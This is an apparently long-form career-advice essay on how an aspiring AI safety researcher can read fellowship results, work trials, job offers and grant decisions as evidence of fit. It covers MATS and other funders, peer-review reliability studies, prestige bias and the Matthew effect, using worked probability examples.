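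Hume did not want to ban AI, because engineers use it on the job. Some colleagues suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But candidates spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, so they would always be catching up with Claude, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch. Hume next tried a harder problem taken from real work at Anthropic, and Claude solved that too.

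The version that finally worked consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language. Early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work. But the test no longer resembles the job, and work samples were expected to predict performance because they resemble the job. Each earlier version lasted only until a better model appeared, so this one may also have stopped working since Hume wrote about it in January 2026.

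Fellowships have different rules on whether applicants may use language models. MATS now forbids using them for any part of an application unless a test or form explicitly permits it, and may disqualify applicants who break the rule. Nanda recommends using them because he wants to know how well people would do research with the tools they would have on the job, though he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output. The coding test for the autumn 2026 MATS cohort supplied an AI assistant and asked applicants to write good evaluations of a model's output. The applicant who described the test found the instructions confusing and the assistant poor, and scored 435 out of 600, but still got a place with OpenAI's safety team.

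A ban on AI use is hard to enforce. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of 2,104 summer 2026 applicants. On the question with the widest coverage, streams ranked 5.1% of applicants with a flagged answer and 9.7% of those whose answer looked human-written. The tool makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English. The figures also can't show whether AI made the applications worse or weaker applicants used it more.

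AI assistance weakens a pass as evidence of fit much more than it weakens a fail. Suppose 60% of well-suited candidates and 20% of others pass a test unaided. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a fail 0.5. Now suppose half of each group has a model take the test, and the model passes 90% of the time. The pass rates become 75% and 55%. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops to 1.4, while that of a fail is 0.56, so a fail is almost as informative as before. If current models can pass a test alone, passing it gives Ana little evidence of fit.

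### The trainees who failed the central screen

A project and a trial of several weeks avoid some of these problems, because the assessor can see how someone's work develops. Nanda designed his selection process to find promising people whose CVs might not stand out, although he calls his own judgments very noisy. In MATS cohort 8.0, five of his eight fellows had little experience with his kind of interpretability. About eight of the 32 people in each trial continue to the full fellowship, based mostly on the two-week project.

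Working in pairs makes that project harder to interpret. If two partners contribute equally and their abilities are unrelated, the quality of their joint work correlates with either person's ability at 0.71 at most, even if the mentor judges the work perfectly.

The trial for summer 2026 ran from 2 February to 6 March, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025). The 23 trainees mentored by Nanda also went through MATS's central selection, where streams ranked 8 of the 14 who had failed the screen and 5 of the 9 who had passed it. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives the two groups average composite scores of 2.12 and 2.87, respectively.

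The result does not establish that the screen missed eight good researchers, because the analysis does not report which streams ranked them, and Nanda may have done so himself. If he did, the result would mean only that he still favoured people he had chosen and trained, while a process based on their applications did not. That disagreement between two assessors can't validate either of them.

Nanda planned to take about eight people. If he ranked no more than eight, other streams must have ranked at least five of the 13 trainees on the lists. That would be better evidence that the screen had undervalued some of them. But he may also have ranked reserves, so this is uncertain. In cohort 8.0, five people who took part in his trial but not his full fellowship found other MATS mentors.

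The analysis draws an equally weak conclusion in the screen's favour. It counts the 14 as correctly identified because their composite scores were clearly below the cutoff, but that would be true however good they were at research. Ratings from mentors who did not know how each person was selected would be a fairer test, but *MATS fellow selection* did not yet have them for this cohort.

If Ana did well in Nanda's trial and badly on the central screen, she could reasonably give the trial more weight when judging her fit for interpretability. Nanda would have seen her first project and two weeks of full-time work, while the screen would have been based only on her written application. Neither result would be much evidence of her fit for control.

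### Why long trials can still mislead

Beth Barnes made hiring decisions based on anything from a skim of a CV to an extended work trial, and felt very uncertain about most of them. In her appendix to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, she recalls that several people she decided not to keep had much better technical skills than she thinks she had at their age. This confused her because she had gone on to lead a project.

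Barnes finds growth harder to judge than skill, and an example shows why. Suppose a manager scores Ana's work at 4 in the first week of a trial and 6 in the last, and Ben's at 7 and then 7.5. Ana seems to have improved by 1.5 points more. But if each score has an independent error of one point, the difference between their improvements has an error of two points, because it combines four scores. The manager can be surer that Ben is better now than that Ana is learning faster.

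A longer trial does not remove the advantage Barnes noticed in candidates who worked from the office or got more of her attention. If Ben sits near the manager and gets help every day, while Ana works remotely and waits until Friday for an answer, Ben will have the same advantage in every week of a four-week trial. Ana should find out how much supervision she will get before a trial begins, and ask for feedback early enough to change how she works.

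Results at one employer may not carry over to another. Lawrence Chan points out that research engineers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research need different skills despite having the same job title. An organisation may also end someone's job because it is short of money, wants to reduce the load on its managers or has changed its research direction.

Some fellowships work as long trials. Anthropic's four-month fellowship has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Not joining doesn't show that a fellow failed the trial. Many of the others took safety jobs elsewhere, and Anthropic does not report how many fellows wanted to stay or received an offer.

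MATS fellows can apply for a 6 to 12 month extension, which requires a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. About 80% of applicants get one. If two-thirds of applicants were well suited to research, and MATS accepted 95% of them and 50% of the others, the overall rate would be the same. Acceptance would then raise Ana's chance of being well suited from 67% to 79%, and refusal would lower it to 17%. Refusal matters more because it is rare and follows months of observation, though she should check whether the problem was her work or only the project.

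### A trial that a researcher can run alone

Ana can compare two research directions without waiting for an employer. Nanda's application task is a good model for a trial of her own, because it sets a time limit, produces a write-up that someone else can judge and is meant to be useful even to people he rejects. She could do two small projects in interpretability and two in control. At 20 hours each, they would take 80 hours, or two full-time weeks.

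She should ask a researcher in each field to suggest or approve the questions, so that one direction does not get easier problems. She also needs equal preparation time for both, since reading about interpretability for a month and control for an afternoon would favor interpretability. She can write down the experience she already has in each field and take it into account. She should have the same AI tools for all four projects and record what she delegated to them.

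The order matters because she will probably improve at research in general. If she does interpretability first and last, with the two control projects in between, steady improvement will help both directions equally. Suppose her first project would earn 5 points in interpretability or 6 in control, and that practice adds a point each time. In this order she would score 5, 7, 8 and 8, averaging 6.5 for interpretability and 7.5 for control, which correctly shows a one-point advantage for control. If she did both interpretability projects first, the averages would be 5.5 and 8.5, and control would look three points better.

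Before she starts, Ana should write down how the projects will be marked and what result would change her mind. Nanda looks for clear writing, good choices of problem, technical skill and scepticism about one's own results, and these criteria would suit both directions. Ana might decide to switch to control if the average score for control is at least a point higher, and otherwise keep her current plan. Committing to a rule in advance stops her from discounting a disappointing project afterwards. She should also predict her scores, so that the trial checks her self-assessment as well as her work.

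The judge should have no stake in Ana's choice and should not know which pieces are hers or which direction she prefers. Ana could mix her write-ups with several by other newcomers and ask an interpretability researcher to rank one set and a control researcher the other. Rankings remove differences in how strictly the judges mark, but hers would be comparable only if the other write-ups are of a similar standard in both fields. If she compared her interpretability work with the successful past applications Nanda provides, and her control work with friends' first attempts, she would appear better at control. If she can't find suitable write-ups, one judge who knows both fields could compare her four projects directly.

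Four projects are few, but much better than two. If Ana is truly one point better at control and each project's score has an independent error of one point, one project in each direction would correctly identify control as her stronger direction about 76% of the time. Two in each would do so 84% of the time, and four in each 92%. When the difference is small, the trial will often favor the wrong direction, but she loses little by choosing it.

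Twenty-hour projects can give Ana a reason to apply for a longer trial in control and a piece of work to show the people who run it, but they can't test how she would handle a difficult problem for six months.

### What job offers and refusals show

John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. His report summarises impressions without saying how many interviewees gave each answer, and fewer of the interviews covered governance than technical research. MATS also has an interest in the report's conclusion that fellowships are an important route into jobs. Even so, the report is unusually direct evidence of how employers in the field decide whom to hire.

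The main obstacle was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations often hire only those who can work with little guidance and contribute immediately. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. AI companies also use existing engineers to fill many of the jobs that put safety research into their products, because the work requires years of software experience and knowledge of the company's systems.

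A refusal can therefore mean that Ana needs more supervision than the team can provide, rather than that she is a poor fit. Personal fit concerns how well she would work after practice, but an employer without supervisors has to judge how well she works now. Every team without an available mentor might reject her, even if she would be an excellent candidate for a team that had one.

Employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They put little faith in ordinary academic references because professors tend to praise all their students. Some wanted fellows to leave with a standard evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. Ana could ask her mentor to write one, ideally with a comparison to earlier fellows. If an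 offer follows her mentor's recommendation, she should not count the two as separate evidence, because the employer may largely have accepted the mentor's opinion.

Interviewees thought three-month fellowships were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some also proposed four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. Four weeks may be enough to see whether someone works well with a particular team, but it would reveal even less about independence than a three-month fellowship.

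An employer could gain from shorter trials, even if they are less accurate, because it could test more people. Suppose a three-month trial has a validity of 0.6 and an employer hires the best of ten people. Assuming normal distributions, the person hired would on average be 0.92 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. If four-week trials had a validity of only 0.45 but let the employer choose from 40 people, the average would be 0.97. However, the 39 people turned down would each have learned less about themselves than they would from a longer trial.

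What an offer shows also depends on the job. Most technical organisations wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. An offer for that kind of job is good evidence that Ana can do the work on that team, but weak evidence that she could set her own agenda. Many organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution. A reader who asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, so Ana should not plan her career around these newer predictions.

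The reason for a refusal can matter more than the refusal itself. Suppose a team would approve 50% of well-suited candidates and 10% of others, but has places for only one in five of the people it approves. If Ana starts with a 30% chance of being well suited, the possible outcomes should change it as follows:

| Outcome | Likelihood ratio | New chance of being well suited |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 5 | 68% |
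| Refusal only because there was no place | 5 | 68% |
| Refusal with no reason given | 0.92 | 28% |
| Refusal because she did not meet the standard | 0.56 | 19% |

In this case, a refusal for lack of a place is as encouraging to Ana as an offer, because either way the team has approved her. This assumes that the team chooses at random among the candidates it approves, and that the reason it gives is true. Employers may blame headcount to be polite, so Ana should ask whether the team would recommend her to another organisation that has a place now. An employer that was only being polite would hesitate to agree.

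## What grant decisions say about the applicant

Ana can do research without a job if she gets a grant to work independently. She might ask for $60,000 to spend six months on an interpretability project. The people evaluating her application will consider her topic, plan and budget as well as her ability, so her fit is only one influence on their decision. Most of them will never have worked with her.

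### Who reads an application

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in AI safety and made 232 grants worth about $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its staff usually find projects through their own research, but they have also invited applications from individuals. Applicants to its *Career development and transition funding* programme had to submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a two-page CV and university transcripts. Reference letters were not on the list of required materials. Staff aimed to decide within six weeks, and sometimes consulted outside advisers or held a brief video interview. In September 2026 the programme moved to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation.

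For research projects, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff invited promising applicants to send a fuller plan and budget, and expected small grants to need only a short video call after that. The person studying Ana's plan might not be a senior researcher, because MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a stream in which fellows help lead grant investigations.

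Until recently, many newcomers applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging a little over $42,000. Most of its managers worked there part-time while doing research or running organisations. In August 2026, the managers announced that the fund would close. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000.

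The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses two groups of readers. About 40 "speculators" can each approve early grants from a personal budget. An application that gets one goes on to the recommenders, who numbered twelve in both 2025 and 2026. They must at least skim it, but they choose which applications to evaluate properly. They estimate how much good each extra dollar would do for the ones they choose, and software combines these estimates with the funder's trust in each recommender to set the amounts. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated had received an early grant. This is not an acceptance rate, because an early grant guarantees an evaluation. Ana would also need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money for her.

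Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, uses a similar method but accepts individuals without a sponsor. A screening team reads every application when it arrives. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, tells evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round, and lets them ignore applications outside their expertise. An evaluator who divided 50 hours equally among 1,000 applications would have three minutes for each.

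At Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, one person can decide on a grant alone. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", many of whom work in AI safety. According to its *Regranting in 2026* (2026), 13 of them gave away $2 million in 2025. In September 2025, a single regrantor paid $32,000 for someone's three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. Regrantors often explain their grants in public comments. In one comment in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a regrantor mentions asking several trusted people about a research team and hearing only praise. Such references are informal, and the applicant may never learn who gave them or what the regrantor asked.

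Acceptance rates are easiest to find for calls with a deadline. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about one applicant in 13, but nearly 60% of those shortlisted. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme that supports many causes besides AI safety, and it funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4%, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The LTFF served more people in Ana's position, but an August 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the fund had not posted a payout report in a long time.

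Feedback depends on how far an application gets. The Alignment Project's staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. According to a comment on Habryka's announcement, SFF asks recommenders to give some positive or negative feedback to the organisations they evaluate. An applicant whose application they only skimmed may therefore hear nothing useful. Coefficient Giving planned to answer everyone who applied to its career programme but did not promise reasons.

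### Four reasons for a refusal

Funders refuse applications because they doubt the person, dislike the project, have a strategy that excludes it, or lack the money. Only the first reason is directly about fit. Coefficient Giving looked for people with the skills to make substantial contributions, so an applicant refused for lacking those skills has learned something important about their fit. But funders rarely assess only the person. The Alignment Project judged first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. If those criteria counted equally, an applicant could lose four-fifths of the marks for reasons other than team capability.

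A weak project is evidence about fit if choosing the project is part of the job. Reviewers who explain that the answer to Ana's research question would not matter are criticising her research taste if she thought of the question herself, but mostly her mentor's taste if the mentor suggested it. An unrealistic budget, which she could correct in an afternoon, would be even weaker evidence about her research.

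A funder's strategy can decide the result before anyone assesses Ana. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marked its favourites and warned that a few others faced a high bar. It was eager to fund practical uses of interpretability, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave, but set a high bar for designing new, more transparent kinds of model. Ana could be equally good at both and have very different chances of funding. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking of importance.

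Coefficient Giving warned that it might turn down promising applicants who had equivalent support elsewhere, because its money would make no difference to them. Strong applicants are more likely to have other offers, so a refusal for this reason might count slightly in Ana's favour.

Legal and administrative problems also affect individuals more than organisations. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund writes in its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grants to individuals were among those that took disproportionate time and created legal risk, and that this gradually influenced which grants the manager would consider. After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds prioritised applications from registered charities over those from individuals for operational reasons. In October 2026, days after recommending a grant to an independent researcher, SFF withdrew its support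 because of the researcher's public statements, which it called contrary to its values. It did not say that its opinion of the research had changed.

The money available can change faster than any researcher's ability. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, but only 20 in 2025, by Manifund's count. In the LTFF's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the managers describe lightly fictionalised applications that they narrowly accepted or refused, and tell donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million across 115 grants. If it had kept to its estimate, some of those applicants would have received much less money, or none, for the same application.

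Funders often turn down an application for several reasons at once. Astral Codex Ten told its 612 unsuccessful applicants that many had great ideas, and that it had turned some down because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had conflicts of interest or didn't have enough money. A conflict of interest can disqualify the evaluator who knows an applicant's work best.

If Ana gets a refusal without a reason, she could ask the funder, "Would you have funded this if your budget had been twice as large?" A yes means the funder approved of both her and the project. She could also ask, "Would you consider funding me to work on something else?" The answer separates doubts about her from doubts about the project. The refusal is no evidence about her fit if the funder excluded her topic before reading about her, but it amounts to a good review if the funder studied her plan and then ran out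 of money.

### How far reviewers agree

Even a refusal based on merit depends on who happened to read the application. The sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole, with Gary Simon, measured this in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). They sent new reviewers 150 proposals that had been submitted to the US National Science Foundation in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which had won funding. The new ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by tossing a coin.

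Pier and co-authors (2018) found much less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the review panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real cancer-research applications. Before discussion, two reviewers' scores differed about as much when they rated the same application as when they rated different ones. Reviewers gave worse scores when they found more weaknesses, but they disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should worsen the score.

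All 25 applications had eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so none was very weak. This narrow range of quality would make the NIH reviewers look less consistent than they would be with ordinary applications, and they may still be able to recognise a bad proposal. The result applies best to Ana if she was close to getting a grant.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its reviewing is, with papers instead of grant proposals. In 2014 it gave 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%, and again each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

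A disagreement rate of about a quarter is worse at NeurIPS than at the National Science Foundation (NSF) because NeurIPS accepted a much smaller share of submissions, and two committees that both reject most papers will agree about many of them by chance. If we assume that reviewers' judgments follow a bell curve, the two NeurIPS committees' judgments in 2014 correlated at about 0.53, and those of the two sets of NSF reviewers in the 1981 study at about 0.7.

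Suppose two AI safety panels agree as well as the 2014 committees did (a correlation of 0.53), and each funds 7.5% of applicants, the Alignment Project's rate. Only about 31% of the people funded by one panel would also get a grant from the other (about 44% if the correlation were 0.7). An applicant refused by the first panel would still have about a 6% chance with the second, compared with 7.5% for someone no panel had judged yet. One refusal is therefore a poor reason for Ana not to apply elsewhere.

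The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published amounts show some of the disagreement within AI safety. In 2025, three groups of recommenders, one with a general brief, one focused on freedom and one on fairness, considered the same pool of applications. The table in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations, and in 33 of them only one of the three groups contributed any money. The general group assigned $46,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the freedom group assigned it $1,561,000. For Lightcone Infrastructure, the general group assigned $1,245,000 and the freedom group $26,000.

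These amounts are not independent ratings. The groups had different goals, and one may have given little because another had already covered what an organisation needed. The table also leaves out everyone who got nothing, and the groups may have agreed about them. But an applicant could have reached a very different conclusion if only the general group had read their application than if only the freedom group had. SFF tells applicants that its recommenders change from round to round and may have different opinions.

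### Whether scores predict later research

Reviewers could disagree with one another and still be right on average. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, tested this with more than 130,000 NIH research grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among these funded grants, those that reviewers scored one standard deviation worse had 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The difference remained after they accounted for the investigators' previous publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that was not obvious from a CV.

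Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, since NIH now funds few applications below that level. Within this group, scores were barely better than chance at separating more productive grants from less productive ones.

Both findings can be true. If scores and later output correlate at only 0.1, the better-scored of two grants will be the more productive one about 53% of the time. Across 100,000 grants, that produces a clear difference in average output between higher- and lower-scored grants, but it hardly helps a panel choose between two applicants. Leaving out the lower scores also weakens the correlation (range restriction). Neither study could observe what refused applicants would have done with the money, so reviewers may be considerably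 better at rejecting hopeless proposals than at ranking good ones.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, later traced what happened to the papers. Reviewers' scores had no relation to later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but if grant reviewers are similar, Ana should take a very low score much more seriously than a narrow miss.

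AI safety funders have not published anything comparable, though Manifund describes some of its early successes. In July 2023, for example, two regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, for six months of work. He went on to help build widely used interpretability tools and now leads the UK AI Security Institute's work on model transparency. But Manifund chose such cases in hindsight from more than 300 grants. They show that a regrantor can spot a good researcher early, but not how often regrantors do so or how many good researchers they refuse.

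### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

A narrow refusal can even precede better work. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who applied for the main NIH research grant between 1990 and 2005, 561 of whom scored just well enough to win and 623 of whom just missed. The two groups had similar records beforehand. Those who missed were more likely to leave, and the setback predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. The rest published about as many papers as the winners over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

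Weaker scientists may have given up after a refusal, which would raise the average of those who remained. This could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Suppose that 10% of the winners had also dropped out, and that none of their papers was highly cited. If everyone publishes equally often, the remaining winners' rate would rise from 13.3% to 13.3 / 0.9, or 14.8%, which is still below 16.1%. To close the gap, about 17% of the winners would have to leave, all without a highly cited paper.

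The calculation would change if the people who left had published unusually many uncited papers. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the actual records. They removed winners with poor records until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near-miss group still did better. They concluded that the setback itself probably improved the work of those who persisted.

It is less clear how refusal led to more highly cited papers. Refused scientists may have worked harder or abandoned a mediocre project, while the winners had to carry out a proposal that reviewers had only just approved. Highly cited papers are only one measure of success. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt found that narrow winners of an early-career grant in the Netherlands later received much more funding than people who had narrowly missed it.

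Ana should be careful about taking comfort from this study, because its subjects already had research posts and could usually apply again. A newcomer whose only income would have been the grant may have to leave the field whatever her ability. The results also apply only to people near the cutoff, not to applicants whom reviewers scored badly. But the two groups were so similar when they applied that a narrow refusal was almost no evidence of lower ability, and some of the people who left because of it might have done very well had they stayed.

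### What each outcome tells the applicant

The Alignment Project and Astral Codex Ten reject about as large a share of applicants as MATS does, so an unexplained rejection should lower Ana's confidence only slightly, as a fellowship rejection would. A grant should raise it much more, though how much depends partly on why the funder supported her. EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to return little or nothing, and a few big successes to justify the rest. Coefficient Giving accepted that applicants' career plans might be unlikely to work out. A funder like this could support Ana while thinking she will probably fail. She could ask how likely the funder thinks she is to finish the project and produce a useful result, and whether it would fund her again if she ran the experiment well but it failed. A funder that supported her mainly for her ability, rather than for the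 project, should say yes to the last question.

How carefully the funder made the decision matters more than the size of the grant. Many Manifund regrants are for less than $5,000, and a regrantor can reasonably spend that on a student's conference travel without forming a firm view of the student's research. A grant for six months' salary, made after an interview and calls to people who have worked with Ana, would be better evidence, particularly if those people had seen her do research.

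If Ana asks for $60,000 and receives $20,000, she should find out what the funder removed and why. A regrantor with a small budget may have given her an unusually large share of it. In SFF's process, the total depends partly on how many recommenders want to contribute, so a small award could mean that one recommender was enthusiastic and the others were indifferent. Coefficient Giving could also reduce a career grant if the recipient had other income. None of these reasons implies a low opinion of her. A funder that offers two months of salary and wants to see results before paying for the rest is making a more cautious judgment. It has given her a work trial, and she will learn more from its decision at the end of those two months than from the first one.

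An invitation to reapply is informative about an applicant if the funder doesn't invite everybody. After its 2025 deadline, Open Philanthropy kept its form open for three months for people it had told to revise and resubmit, and set a high bar for other late applicants. The people it invited had passed some test of merit. SFF automatically moves late applications to its next round, so being moved reflects nothing about the applicant.

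Ana can learn why she was turned down from the advice that comes with an invitation to reapply. If the funder wants to see a small pilot experiment first, it probably accepts the topic but doubts the plan. If it suggests spending a year on a research team, it doubts that she is ready to work alone, though she could still be a very good fit for interpretability under supervision. If it names nothing she could change, the invitation may only be polite, and she would do better to send the same proposal to a different funder.

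## How prestige, networks and shared views distort the signals

Suppose Ana wins a fellowship, then a job offer, then a grant. She can count these as three opinions of her work only if each assessor judged it separately. The fellowship may have impressed the employer, and the funder may have phoned her mentor. All three assessors may have admired her university or shared her views about which AI risks matter most. Influences like these can make her look better or worse than her work deserves, and they make the decisions agree more than separate judgments would.

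### Prestige

Researchers can measure the effect of prestige by showing the same work to different reviewers and varying only what they know about the author. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports such a test at a computer science conference. Each paper had four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions. Seeing a famous author multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63, seeing a top university by 1.58, and seeing a top company by 2.10. If a reviewer who can't see the names has a 30% chance of recommending a paper, these effects would raise the chance to about 41%, 40% and 47%.

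Some of the difference may have arisen before anyone read a paper, when reviewers asked for the papers they wanted. Those who could see names asked for about 22% fewer papers but showed a stronger preference for ones from top institutions. The experiment stopped before the final discussions, so it can't show how many decisions prestige changed. Tomkins and colleagues describe an older experiment at an economics journal, in which hiding names made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but authors at middling ones did better when reviewers knew who they were.

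Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, found a larger effect with a more extreme contrast in prestige. They sent reviewers a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. Reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Among the 313 whose invitation had named no author, 22.6% recommended rejection when the paper carried Smith's name, 48.2% when it carried no name and 65.4% when it carried Inoua's.

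The penalty for being unknown was less certain in ordinary conditions. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were milder, and the paper no longer did significantly worse than the anonymous version. The study also used only one paper, and few fellowship applicants compete with a Nobel laureate.

Reviewers may have good reason to favour a famous author, since a laureate's papers may well be better on average. But if a fellowship chose Ana partly because she went to a famous university, the offer already reflects her degree, and she would be counting the same fact twice if she treated the degree as further evidence. Someone from an obscure university who gets the same offer probably had to do better on everything else.

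Prestige can also make assessors look more reliable than they are. According to Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), reviewers disagreed more about the same paper when they could not see who had written it. Seeing the names had probably given them a shared reason to score it high or low. Hiding the names also reduced prestige bias less than one might hope.

Chance can matter more than prestige. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac and colleagues (2025) compared reviews of 530 conference submissions with and without the authors' names. Reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors, but the top-rated submissions from the two kinds of review overlapped by only 40%, partly because the reviews were noisy. If Ana loses a place to someone from a better-known university, she can't assume the university was the reason.

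Language models can have similar biases. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, ten papers with invented authors. It gave papers lower quality scores when the author was listed at one of two little-known state universities than when the author was listed at Harvard or Stanford. The effect on its recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly not robust. Current models may behave differently, and assessing a paper is not the same as assessing an application. But when one model grades everyone, as in MATS's selection for summer 2026, any such bias applies to every application, whereas the biases of different human reviewers may partly cancel out. If a low grade from the model keeps Ana from reaching five streams, she has received only one judgment.

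### How one success leads to the next

Early success can also bring later success without any difference in ability, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that ranks applicants who recently finished their PhDs and gives €250,000 to each applicant above a line. They compared applicants just above the line with those just below it, whose scores were almost identical.

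Over the next eight years, applicants who narrowly won the first grant received more than twice as much money from later grants as those who narrowly missed it, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to win a particular mid-career grant (26% against 10%) and to become full professors (28% against 19%). Yet the first grant produced no visible jump in publications or citations.

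Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed roughly a third of the gap. The rest of the gap may have arisen because the first grant impressed later panels or gave the winners time to write better proposals.

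A larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker effect. It analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, 20% of funded applicants and 18% of unfunded ones later won another grant from the same funder, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all applicants, people who had won were more likely to apply again, but an earlier grant did not reliably improve their later review scores. The evidence that winners keep applying is therefore stronger than the evidence that an earlier grant sways reviewers.

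Traag and colleagues also give Ana less reason to take comfort from the scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant and went on to write more highly cited papers. They found a similar advantage among narrow losers who reapplied, but not among narrow losers as a whole. This suggests that losers with highly cited work were more likely to reapply, rather than that being refused improved anyone's research. Removing the weakest winners, as Wang and colleagues did in one test, can't fully correct for this.

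In AI safety, a fellowship gives Ana a line on her CV, a mentor who can recommend her and colleagues who hear about jobs. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* concludes that MATS alumni mostly credited connections and a stronger CV rather than new skills. The survey counts given earlier support this less clearly, because about as many alumni mentioned skills as a stronger CV. Still, many alumni benefited from being selected as well as from what they learned. In an earlier MATS survey, only 8% said the programme had made the quality of their publication "much higher".

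Suppose Ana starts with a 30% chance of being well suited to research, and a fellowship offer with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises it to 68%. An employer then hires mainly from that fellowship, taking 60% of its well-suited fellows and 50% of the others, so among fellows the job offer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A funder that favors people with such jobs then approves 70% of the well-suited ones and 60% of the others, a ratio of about 1.17. Together, the three successes have a likelihood ratio of 7 and raise her chance from 30% to 75%. If she had treated each as independent evidence with a ratio of 5, she would have estimated 98%.

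The same reasoning applies to failures. If Ana narrowly misses the fellowship and the employer then turns her down because she has no mentor to recommend her, the second refusal adds little new evidence about her ability. If she stops applying, her lack of later grants is no evidence about her ability.

### Referees inside the field

AI safety is small enough for many of Ana's assessors to know one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a tight circle of donors who fund many of the field's training programmes, and researchers whose friends, partners and colleagues work at the same few organisations. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that applicants he already knew were much easier to deal with than strangers, whom he had to vet.

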